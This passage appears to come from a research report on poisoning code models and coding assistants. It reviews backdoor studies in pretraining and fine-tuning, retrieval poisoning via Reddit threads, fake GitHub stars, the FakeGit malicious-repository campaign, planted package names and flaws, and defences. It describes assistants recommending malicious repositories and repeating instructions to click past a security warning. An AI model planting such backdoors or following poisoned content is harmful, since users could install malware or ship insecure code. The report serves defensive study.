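Scale is a bigger obstacle for most owners. The 10% in the experiment was a share of all the data used to fine-tune the model. An organisation that publishes a large dataset could alter 10% of it, and the method might deter someone from fine-tuning a model on that dataset alone. But 10% of The Stack v3's training set would be about 1.6 TB of code, far more than Ruth could alter by changing every file in `tidecalc`.

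## How much planted data does it take, and would it survive real training?

Most of the code experiments so far planted at least 0.2% of the data in one training run. In The Stack v3's training set, that would be almost 10 billion tokens, which is a lot for an outsider to plant. Whether anyone could realistically poison a large model therefore depends on whether the share of planted documents matters or their number.

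If an attack's success depends on the planted share of the training data, adding clean data makes the attack harder, but if it depends on the number of planted documents, the same few hundred could affect a model of any size. Suppose 250 documents are just enough to change a model trained on 12 billion tokens. The table shows how many would be needed for larger datasets under each theory.

| Training data | If the share matters | If the number matters |
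|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 5,400 | 250 |
| 4.9 trillion tokens (The Stack v3's training set) | 102,000 | 250 |

### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested the first two rows. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every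 combination three times.

The planted documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic says the team chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. Researchers can reliably test for planted flaws in code only after further training the model to write code.

The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which reflects how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means each token is, on average, as uncertain as a pick from 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

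With 100 planted documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model. With 250, it worked on all four model sizes, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, and this 22-fold difference had little effect on the result.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in tests that took less compute. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples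 made little difference.

### Does the result apply to code?

The Stack v2 began with 3.28 billion unique files, so 250 files would be about one in 13 million. If all 250 remained in the filtered list of 583 million files that Jahanshahi and Mockus audited, they would be one in 2.3 million. The gap from Souly and colleagues' experiment is smaller when measured in tokens. The 420,000 planted tokens would be about one in 1.8 million of StarCoder2's source code tokens, a third of the lowest share tested.

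Going from gibberish to code is the bigger leap, because a model that plants a security flaw has to recognise where the flaw fits and write working code around it, rather than just abandon normal text when it sees the trigger. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for flawed code or for larger models, and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant flawed code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour, such as stealing data.

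The code experiments support this caution. Aghakhani and colleagues had some success with only 160 planted files, but they tested fine-tuning and measured success generously. Rubel and colleagues used a much larger share of planted data and still failed to teach their models some of the flaws. The number of documents needed probably depends on the behaviour being taught, even if it doesn't depend much on the size of the dataset.

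### Evidence for and against a fixed number

*SilentCall* (2026) tested how much planted data it takes to backdoor an agent, using 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The planted examples taught the agent to make a hidden tool call, which is a request to run a program or use a service. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time, and no run with fewer than 750 planted examples reached that level. Even when 750 examples made up 49% of the data, the result was borderline, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples. Near the threshold, chance differences between training runs decided the outcome.

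This supports the idea that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number was several times higher than 250. The two figures come from different behaviours, stages of training and definitions of success, so neither is a general threshold.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a fine-tuning attack that depended on the share of planted examples rather than their number. The attack gave models a strong liking for a subject, such as Catholicism. A mixture of 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean. Both mixtures were 40% planted, so the result fits the claim. It would also fit if the attack only needed a minimum number of planted examples and both mixtures had exceeded it.

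Clarke and colleagues found that both quantities matter, in the experiments where clean data helped a model learn to answer in German after a trigger. They needed about 500 planted examples among 100,000 clean ones before the model learned the behaviour. When they kept the total at 30,000, it answered in German most often, 59% of the time, when 30% of the examples were planted. It never did so when all of them were. They offer a formula for how strongly the model shows the planted behaviour, from 0 to 1:

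L = 1 / (1 + C/P + C/(A + qN)).

P is the number of planted examples and N the number of clean ones. The value of q ranges from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the planted ones, to 1, when they are the same kind of task. A and C are constants, which the researchers set to 50 and 1,500 for illustration.

In this model, the number of planted examples sets a ceiling on L, and similar clean data brings L closer to it. With 5,000 planted examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind makes the last term almost zero and raises L to 76%. The measured rates were 0% and 72%. With 250 planted examples, L can't exceed 1/(1 + 6), or 14%, however much clean data there is.

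The effect also appeared in an image classifier trained to misread digits that had a small white patch. Adding clean digits raised the attack's success rate from 10% to 61% on kinds of digit the researchers had never poisoned. A developer who tested a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore conclude it was harmless, then create the backdoor by mixing it with clean data.

The formula has limits. In the experiments, adding clean data weakened the effect again once the model saw, on average, less than one planted example per update. In a large pretraining run, 250 planted documents are far rarer than that, yet they worked for Souly and colleagues, so fine-tuning results may be a poor guide to pretraining.

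The share of corrupted data does matter for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, and the exponent changed with the model's size and the length of training. They did not test backdoors, which can leave general quality almost unchanged.

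### Getting into the training data

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, but a real attacker would first have to get documents included in a training dataset. Anthropic considers getting them included the attacker's main limitation, more important than the exact number of documents.

The best-known early study is *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) by Carlini and others. According to Souly and colleagues, it argued that an attacker could potentially manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. Wikipedia supplied 6.1 billion of StarCoder2's tokens, and 6.5% of those would be nearly 400 million, almost a thousand times as many as in the 250 documents. These figures are upper estimates of what might be possible and don't measure any actual attack.

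*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned Through Computational Propaganda* (Graf and others, 2026) found that planted content can enter realistic web-crawling pipelines, according to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

Getting public code collected is fairly easy, at least for open datasets. The crawl for The Stack v3, for example, could include an original project with no stars.

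Next, deduplication would reduce 250 identical files to one, but quality filters could miss a flaw in an ordinary-looking file. If only one planted file in ten survived these steps, an attacker would need 2,500 files to leave 250 in the training set. None of the studies discussed here has measured what fraction of planted code survives a commercial company's pipeline.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer examines the data and the trained model. That advantage depends on how closely the developer examines them.

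### Bought stars

Some dataset builders use stars to choose repositories or to decide which copy of a file to keep, so fake stars could affect what a model learns from. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that had done almost nothing except star one repository, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories at about the same time.

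One study found about 6 million suspected fake stars on GitHub. After removing weaker cases, it identified 18,617 repositories that had probably run fake-star campaigns. At the peak in July 2024, these repositories made up 16.7% of all those that received at least 50 stars that month. Fake stars were still no more than about 1% of all new stars, because most of the repositories were small.

The researchers couldn't check directly whether a star was fake. But 90% of the suspected repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that most of the suspicions were right. Their tool also found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign.

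Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and the researchers think they were probably malware aimed at people who downloaded them. Only 229 of the 18,617 had links to packages in a registry, and few of those packages had many users. The study reports no evidence that anyone bought the stars to influence a training set.

Even so, these results matter for datasets that rely on stars. Sellers usually offer at least 50 stars at a time, while the daVinci-LLM crawl required only ten per repository. A high star count is therefore weak evidence that a repository is trustworthy. Most campaign repositories were active for less than ten days, so a single-snapshot crawl would miss many of them. But if a crawler copies one, deleting it from GitHub doesn't remove it from the dataset.

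Fake stars could also influence models indirectly, by persuading people to use a library and write more code with it, but the evidence here is less worrying. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with 1% more real stars. After two months, the association turned slightly negative. These correlations don't show that fake stars caused either change.

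### Outlasting clean training

A planted behaviour also has to survive the rest of pretraining. Souly and colleagues first taught Pythia to switch languages nearly every time it saw the trigger, then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The behaviour slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier data. They tried only three mixtures, too few to explain why the rate varied.

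Post-training is a harder test because it directly changes how a model responds to requests. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and others planted 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to 7 billion parameters. According to Souly and colleagues, the tendency to write gibberish lasted through both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Souly and colleagues did not test post-training on their own pretrained models, and they call the earlier findings inconclusive.

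The October 2026 experiment by Hu and colleagues comes closest to a modern coding agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of which was planted. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that work in a terminal. This post-training included supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable results.

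The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after all post-training, for the more effective of two kinds of planted document.

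| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training barely weakened the behaviour. With the file path, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Clean models never ran the command, and poisoned models almost never ran it without the trigger. Poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on general tests.

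For these percentages, the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, the agent would score about 93%, even though only about 8% of its attempts would be dangerous. The score still matters for a product with many users, because an attacker may need only one success.

The highest rates also took far more than 250 documents, since a 0.1% share of the training data was about 500,000 planted documents. With only 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the largest model ran the command for 1.4% of requests, again counting a request if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. This rate came from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents gave a lower rate, 0.8%, so the figures are noisy. Hu and colleagues did not test the stronger trigger, the file path,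 with these smaller amounts.

The experiment shows that a harmful action planted in pretraining can survive clean post-training, but not that a few hundred documents are enough to plant one that works often. Larger models were more vulnerable in every setup, and Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable, though that is a large extrapolation from models with 4 billion parameters. They also point out that many developers now add a stage after pretraining that emphasises high-quality data, and that its effect on planted behaviour is unknown.

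Post-training can also remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes one planted in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters by altering examples of refusals used in supervised fine-tuning. Altering 2% of the refusal examples gave a success rate above 90%, but DPO on clean data then switched the backdoor off.

The results may differ because of what the DPO data covered. In that experiment, the data taught models how to handle harmful requests, which was the behaviour the backdoor had changed. Hu and colleagues also used preference data about safe conversation, but their backdoor concerned terminal commands. If this explanation is right, post-training removes a planted behaviour only when it covers similar situations, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't be sure of covering them. The two experiments also planted the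 backdoor at different stages, so this comparison doesn't settle the question.

### Poisoned data for coding agents

If an attacker can reach the post-training data directly, the planted behaviour doesn't have to outlast pretraining. Post-training datasets are also smaller, so a thousand examples, roughly the number needed for the agent in *SilentCall*, could be a large part of a specialised fine-tuning set but would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus.

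Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of how another agent completed a task. An attacker could alter a public dataset of traces, or tamper with the websites and tools an agent uses while a developer records its work, so that the developer unknowingly creates poisoned examples. An attacker could also publish a model containing a backdoor, which a developer then trains further. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* reports that backdoors were easy to plant in agents this way.

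Microsoft published a similar warning in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

It is less clear how easily an outsider could reach this data. Hu and colleagues say that post-training data is usually private and safe. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that it is less well studied whether such attacks are practical. Developers who download public datasets, such as the collections of worked reasoning that Chaudhari and colleagues altered, probably face a higher risk than companies that write and check their own data.

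### Has anyone done it to a deployed model?

The studies above are demonstrations in which the researchers controlled the data, the training or both. None documents an outsider changing a deployed coding assistant's behaviour by planting public data. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they did not show that their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

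Using a related technique called Lazarus, Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, the small units that make up a model. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). We can't infer much about poisoned data from this, because Lazarus requires access to the model's stored weights, which someone who only posts files on GitHub doesn't have.

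The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a planted flaw can look like the mistakes models make anyway. To confirm a case, the developer would have to find the planted files in its training data and show that a model trained without them behaves differently.

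## How do repositories and forum posts steer assistants that search the web?

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants material on a page that an assistant is likely to fetch while working. The page only has to turn up in a search, whereas an attacker who plants training data has to wait for a model developer to collect it, keep it and train on it.

### From a question to an answer

An assistant's model usually writes its own search queries, and these can differ each time. If a programmer asks for the best way to download 400 pages in Python, the model might search for "requests vs httpx speed" and then "python async http client". The search engine returns a ranked list of links, each with a short extract, or snippet. The model either answers from the snippets or fetches some of the full pages.

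Search results are often too long for the model's input, so software has to select from them. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes how this selection works in three open research agents, which run many searches and write a report with sources. Co-STORM keeps up to 1,000 words from each round of searching, and STORM keeps up to 4,000. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three closest in meaning to each section of its report.

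To compare meanings, software uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an invented example. If the question is (3, 4) and a page is (5, 0), their similarity is 15/25, or 0.6. Suppose the page's owner adds some words that programmers often use in such questions, and the page becomes (4, 4). The similarity rises to 0.99, although the page's advice is no better.

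When an assistant searches the web, its model combines the selected text with what it learned in training. Using this text doesn't change the model's weights, so a new page can affect the assistant's answers as soon as its search system includes the page.

A web page can start to steer assistants within a day of being published. BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours, he said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. This was an easy case, because there were probably few competing pages on the subject.

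The attacks below rely on persuasive content, such as a false recommendation or a flawed example, rather than on prompt injection, in which a page contains hidden commands for the assistant.

### One altered page, many answers

An attacker can't predict an agent's exact queries, but different queries often lead to the same pages. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured this overlap using 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects including cancelling Comcast internet service, Mexican restaurants and dating apps. None of the groups was about programming, and the closest was antivirus software. The researchers chose subjects where people often consult forums and manipulation could be profitable or harmful, so their figures don't describe web searches in general.

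User-generated pages made up 17–23% of the web addresses that the three open agents retrieved, and more than half of these pages came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each agent retrieved the same user-generated page for two or more questions, and one page came up for 16 questions.

For each agent and group, the researchers chose the user-generated page that had come up most often and wrote a sentence of about 13 words promoting something fictional, such as an Austin restaurant called Sol Azteca. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the agent and, if the chosen page was among them, added the sentence to that page's snippet. The researchers never posted the sentence anywhere. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

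| Outcome | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the altered page, share of all runs | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Cited the altered page, share of all runs | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Mentioned the fictional name, share of all runs | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Cited the altered page, if retrieved | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Mentioned the fictional name, if retrieved | 51% | 49% | 38% |

The abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the attacker's content, but in the detailed results this is the share that mentioned the fictional name among runs that retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the name. Citing a page also doesn't always mean repeating its advice, since Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it but mentioned the name only half of the time.

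The agents never mentioned the name without retrieving the altered page, so the overall rate is simply

share of runs that retrieve the page × share of those that mention the name.

For STORM, this is 0.76 × 0.49, or 37%. If an altered thread about Python libraries came up in only 5% of relevant searches, the same 49% rate would put the recommendation in about 2.4% of answers. The attack's success on programming questions would therefore depend heavily on how often those questions lead to the same editable page, which the study did not measure.

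Altering three pages instead of one raised the overall mention rate to 33–46%. Among runs that retrieved the altered page, the fictional name appeared in 30–89% of reports about brunch, 20–60% of those about antivirus software and 0–30% of those about cryptocurrency investments. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency.

In the snippet test, the researchers assumed that a search engine would choose the planted sentence for its extract. In a second test, they gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long. They added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per group. This text was at most 4% of what an agent typically retrieved, but the fictional name appeared in 18–31% of all reports. When the agent had retrieved an altered thread, the name appeared in 30–53% of reports.

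Because the researchers posted nothing, they could not test whether moderators would remove a planted comment or how soon it would reach a search index. They also couldn't intercept commercial agents' searches, so they only counted those agents' citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (3 of 748). OpenAI's agent may have read more such pages without citing them.

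After moderators of supplement forums reported similar attacks, the team ran another 460 questions, all about supplements, through Co-STORM. It retrieved altered content for 21.5% of them and mentioned a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

### The FakeGit campaign

Attackers have also used GitHub to reach people who ask assistants for software. *AgentBaiting* (2026), a report by the secure-browser company Island, describes a campaign called FakeGit with about 7,600 malicious repositories and 6,600 accounts. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or as MCP servers, which are programs that connect an assistant to another service, such as email or a database. This wave of fake AI tools peaked in April 2026.

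The attackers copied real projects and imitated established developers, in one case with a username that differed by one character. They used each repository's README, the introductory page that GitHub displays, to tell visitors to download a ZIP file and run the program inside. One supposed connector for the data platform Databricks contained only a script launcher and a script disguised as a text file. The campaign's malware steals passwords and active login sessions.

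Public directories of skills and MCP servers listed these repositories more than 600 times. Some directories copied the attackers' README, which gave assistants another page to find. Island also counted over 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. This total doesn't show how many people ran the malware, or how many found it through an assistant.

Island tested whether assistants would recommend the fakes by asking Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and give installation instructions. Claude Code searched the web and opened a harmless repository and a malicious one. It recommended the harmless one but listed the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its instructions, including how to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude Code examined the malicious repository more closely, recognised the suspicious contents and refused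 to recommend it.

When asked for a link to a free MCP server for Walmart, both Gemini and ChatGPT recommended the same malicious repository, which had five stars. It was Gemini's first recommendation. ChatGPT listed it among three options and called it the best place to start.

The report gives the prompts but not the number of runs, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The requests may also have been unusually risky, because searches for free tools with a narrow purpose return few genuine ones. In these examples, the assistants only passed on links or instructions, and a person would still have had to run the file.

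Earlier in 2026, the security company Straiker AI had reported a similar campaign that used fake MCP servers to spread the same malware as FakeGit, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories*.

An assistant that can edit a project could add a harmful package itself. ReversingLabs, another security company, found malicious versions of an npm package called `@validate-sdk/v2`, which was presented as a data-validation tool but sent passwords and keys to attackers. ReversingLabs says the attackers' packages have fooled coding agents more successfully than people. In February 2026, a commit added the package to an automated cryptocurrency trading program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus was a co-author of that commit. But a co-author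 credit doesn't show whether the model or a person chose the package, or whether a web search was involved.

### Planted package names

Some coding assistants search a fixed collection of manuals and example code instead of the whole web. Researchers can plant documents in such a collection and measure how the generated code changes.

In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tried to make models import a package name chosen by an attacker, such as `matplotlib_safe` instead of `matplotlib`. The attacker could register that name, as in slopsquatting, but without waiting for models to invent it.

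The researchers added two pieces of text to existing documents. One was an often meaningless string of up to 20 tokens, meant to bring the document's embedding closer to those of likely questions. A program started with a blank string, repeatedly tried different tokens and positions, and kept the changes that raised the similarity most.

The other was a comment, placed beside the import line, that recommended the false package, for example by calling it more secure or reliable. The researchers had several models write such comments and translated them into eight languages. They then kept the version that made a small model running on their own computer most likely to write the false name. They used 80% of their programming questions to design the attack and the rest to test it.

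The table shows how often the generated code imported the false package, for a selection of packages and models.

| False package | Language | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `matplotlib_safe` | Python | 68% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| `pandas_v2` | Python | 36% | 38% | 20% | 23% |
| `malware_seaborn` | Python | 53% | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| `requstss` | Python | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
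| `rsscraper` | Rust | 63% | 67% | 47% | 96% |
| `uuid_safe` | JavaScript | 10% | 1% | 4% | 5% |

Ye and colleagues highlight success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as Matplotlib. For `matplotlib_safe`, only GPT-4o-mini reached that level, while the other five target models ranged from 3% to 27%. The models almost always rejected `requstss`, the name of a real malicious package, probably because they recognised the misspelling of Requests. But they often accepted `malware_seaborn`, despite the word "malware" in its name. Some of these rates come from very few questions, apparently eight for `requstss` and 15 for `malware_seaborn`.

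On average, more than seven of the ten documents the model received with each question were poisoned, although the planted documents for `matplotlib_safe` made up only 0.15% of the collection. An attacker would have to control most of the top results to create the same conditions on the open web. However, the attack began to succeed more often when planted documents made up only about 0.01% of the collection, or 3% of the documents about Matplotlib.

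The attack's success also depended on the embedding model. For `pandas_v2`, the success rate against GPT-4o-mini fell from 36% to between 1% and 30% when the collection used a different embedding model from the one the researchers had designed the attack for. They also give examples of fooling the coding assistants Cursor and Copilot, but don't report success rates for them.

### Planted security flaws

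A retrieved example can also lead a model to write insecure code, even when no suspicious package is involved. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) added 85 flawed Java and C functions to a collection of 12,053 corrected functions from real projects. Each flawed function targeted one programming task that a user might request.

One of the original functions downloads a log file. It checks the requested filename so that a visitor can't read files outside the log folder. The flawed version replaces this check with a command that only removes spaces around the name. For flaws of this type, the researchers also added a comment falsely claiming that the code validates all file paths.

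The flawed function was among the top three search results for all 85 tasks. The table shows how many of the generated programs contained the intended flaw.

| Model | Flawed programs, out of 85 | With added security advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 68 | 34 |
| Code Llama, 13 billion | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16 billion | 68 | 51 |

Code Llama wrote the same type of flaw for 25 tasks even when the researchers supplied safe versions of the functions, so the poisoning accounted for only 54 of the 79 flawed programs. The false comments made little difference, as 77 attacks on Code Llama succeeded without them. Rewording the users' requests hardly helped either, as 78 attacks still succeeded.

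The setup favoured the attacker. Each flawed function closely matched a test question, and the pool held only about 12,000 others. For 50 tasks the researchers had not prepared for, a flawed function was retrieved eight times, and the model wrote a flawed program in six of those cases. The counts also depend on which AI model judged the code. A second judge classed all of Qwen's programs as flawed, while the main judge classed 80% that way.

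All three models are small, but the much stronger agents that Sun and colleagues tested also copied flaws from code they read.

Retrieved discussions can also make code safer. *SOSecure* (2025) describes a system that finds relevant Stack Overflow comments about security and uses them to revise a model's code. In one example, a web program passed a visitor's input straight to the command line. A Stack Overflow comment warned against the setting that made this possible, and the revised program no longer had the flaw. An assistant that blocked all user-generated sites would miss such warnings.

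### Marketing on Reddit aimed at AI answers

Companies already post on Reddit in the hope that chatbots will repeat what they say, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation (GEO). Reddit is attractive for this because it was the most-cited site across ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Google's AI Mode in May 2026, according to the marketing-data company Semrush. The Space Lab's *Reddit Is Fighting AI SEO Spam Before Every Recommendation Becomes an Ad* (2026) reports the finding.

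Shanzila Ahmed, whose start-up ReachLLM sells such services, said ChatGPT had cited some of its posts within a day, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). Reddit had already removed some of those posts, and Ahmed responded by continuing to publish new ones.

Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that moderators of the Reddit community r/biohackers accused companies selling peptides and hormone treatments of planting posts for chatbots to find. The moderators responded by limiting these subjects to weekly threads. Such promotion can be hard to spot. A campaign may begin with a vague question that attracts many replies, some of which mention a brand. According to Jacobs in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, the accounts often have ordinary posting histories, and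 some belong to real people who are paid or otherwise rewarded.

OtterlyAI, a marketing-software company, reported that it set up four Reddit communities for a 60-day experiment and promoted them with artificial engagement. AI answers cited this content 474 times before Reddit removed all four communities and their 240 posts for content manipulation, according to *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026). The citations show that the posts reached AI answers, but not that the answers recommended anything.

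Reddit says it catches about 25,000 spam posts and comments and blocks 23 million views of spam a day. It also cancels nearly two million fake votes a day and makes suspicious accounts prove that a human runs them, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Volunteer community moderators were responsible for more than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025.

According to Reddit, users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026. Engadget reports this as a drop from the previous three months, but The Star and Kumari's *Why AI-generated spam is becoming a bigger threat to online communities* report it as a drop from a year earlier. Reddit can count only the spam it recognises, so its figures would exclude successful covert promotion.

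None of these reports documents a paid Reddit campaign for a programming library or developer tool. The communities they name deal with subjects such as health, skincare, music, cleaning and shopping. Companies that sell hosting, databases or login services have a similar incentive to run such campaigns, since an assistant's recommendation could bring them paying customers. The incentive is weaker for a free library like HTTPX. If an assistant cites a Reddit thread that praises a tool, readers can't tell from the citation alone whether the praise is genuine.

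### When live pages become training data

A planted post can influence an assistant's search results and, later, the training of new models. Reddit's chief operating officer has called the site's comments "foundational" to training AI models, according to a Business Insider headline cited by Marketplace. If Reddit deletes a promotional comment, search engines should eventually drop it, but a copy that a developer has already collected may stay in a training set.

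Malicious repositories could also enter training data. FakeGit's wave of AI-tool repositories appeared after the crawl for The Stack v3, but a later crawl could collect any that remain online. If that crawl followed v3's rules, the training set would exclude the READMEs and ZIP files used in the attack but could include source code copied from legitimate projects.

Retrieved advice can also enter training data through the code an assistant writes from it. Suppose an assistant reads a paid Reddit comment and writes `import httpx`, and the programmer publishes the file on GitHub. A later training set could include that file and list the programmer's repository as its source, with no record of the Reddit comment.

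## Which defences work, and at what cost?

Several organisations can stop planted material before it reaches a programmer's project, but each controls only part of the route.

| Stage | Defence | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Removing fake accounts, bought votes and malicious repositories | Platforms such as GitHub and Reddit |
| Before training | Fixed snapshots, limits per source, file filters | Model developers and dataset builders |
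| After training | Testing a model for planted behaviour | Model developers, and outsiders with enough access |
| After a harmful suggestion | Tracing it to training files | The model's developer |
| During a task | Blocking or down-ranking editable sites | The assistant's developer, sometimes the user |
| Before installation | Package checks, approved lists, pinned versions | Registries, assistants' developers and programmers |
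| Before release | Code scanning and review | Programmers |

### Fixed snapshots and limits per source

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each model developer downloads the content separately. Someone who later gains control of an address can replace the content there. To guard against this, the people who compile the list can record a hash of each file, and developers can reject any download whose hash doesn't match. The check takes little computation, but it also rejects pages that their owners have edited for legitimate reasons.

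A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed. A file that already contained a planted flaw when the snapshot was taken would pass the check. Keeping the exact files also lets the developer search them if the model later writes something harmful.

A limit on how much one source can contribute would stop an attacker from getting hundreds of files into the training data through a single repository. It works less well against attackers with many accounts. The FakeGit campaign had almost as many accounts as repositories, so even a limit of one repository per account could have let most of the repositories through. Such a limit would also exclude a lot of code from honest programmers with many projects. None of the studies discussed here measured how well snapshots or source limits stop an attack.

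### Filtering the files

Removing code that scanners such as Semgrep and CodeQL flag can reduce accidental flaws, as the experiment by Improta and colleagues showed. Planted flaws are harder to catch, because an attacker can run the same scanner and rewrite the code until it passes.

In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested filters against eight published attacks. Each attack planted 20 files, or 140 in one case, among 80,000 clean Python files. The planted code built web pages from templates without the usual protection against malicious input.

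CodeQL missed 47–100% of the planted files, depending on the attack, and found none in four of the eight attacks. In one of those four, the flawed code was inside comments, which scanners usually ignore but models learn from. In another, the library's name was encoded, and the program decoded it only when it ran.

Anomaly filters look for files that differ from the rest. Those tested grouped files by the model's internal representations and missed 55–91% of the planted files, which closely resembled ordinary code. A filter that used an AI model to find suspicious files missed 62–89%.

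Newer AI models are much better at recognising disguised flaws. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports a test with 300 flawed programs. The table shows how often each model found the flaw without a hint about what to look for.

| Model | Code disguised to evade scanners | Code disguised further to evade GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 12% |
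| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 89% |

All 300 programs were flawed, so the test can't measure how often these models would flag safe code. That rate matters a great deal when almost every file is safe.

### One billion files, 250 of them planted

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a billion files and 250 of them are planted. A filter catches 90% of the planted files and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 225 planted files and about 10 million clean ones, so the share of flagged files that are planted is

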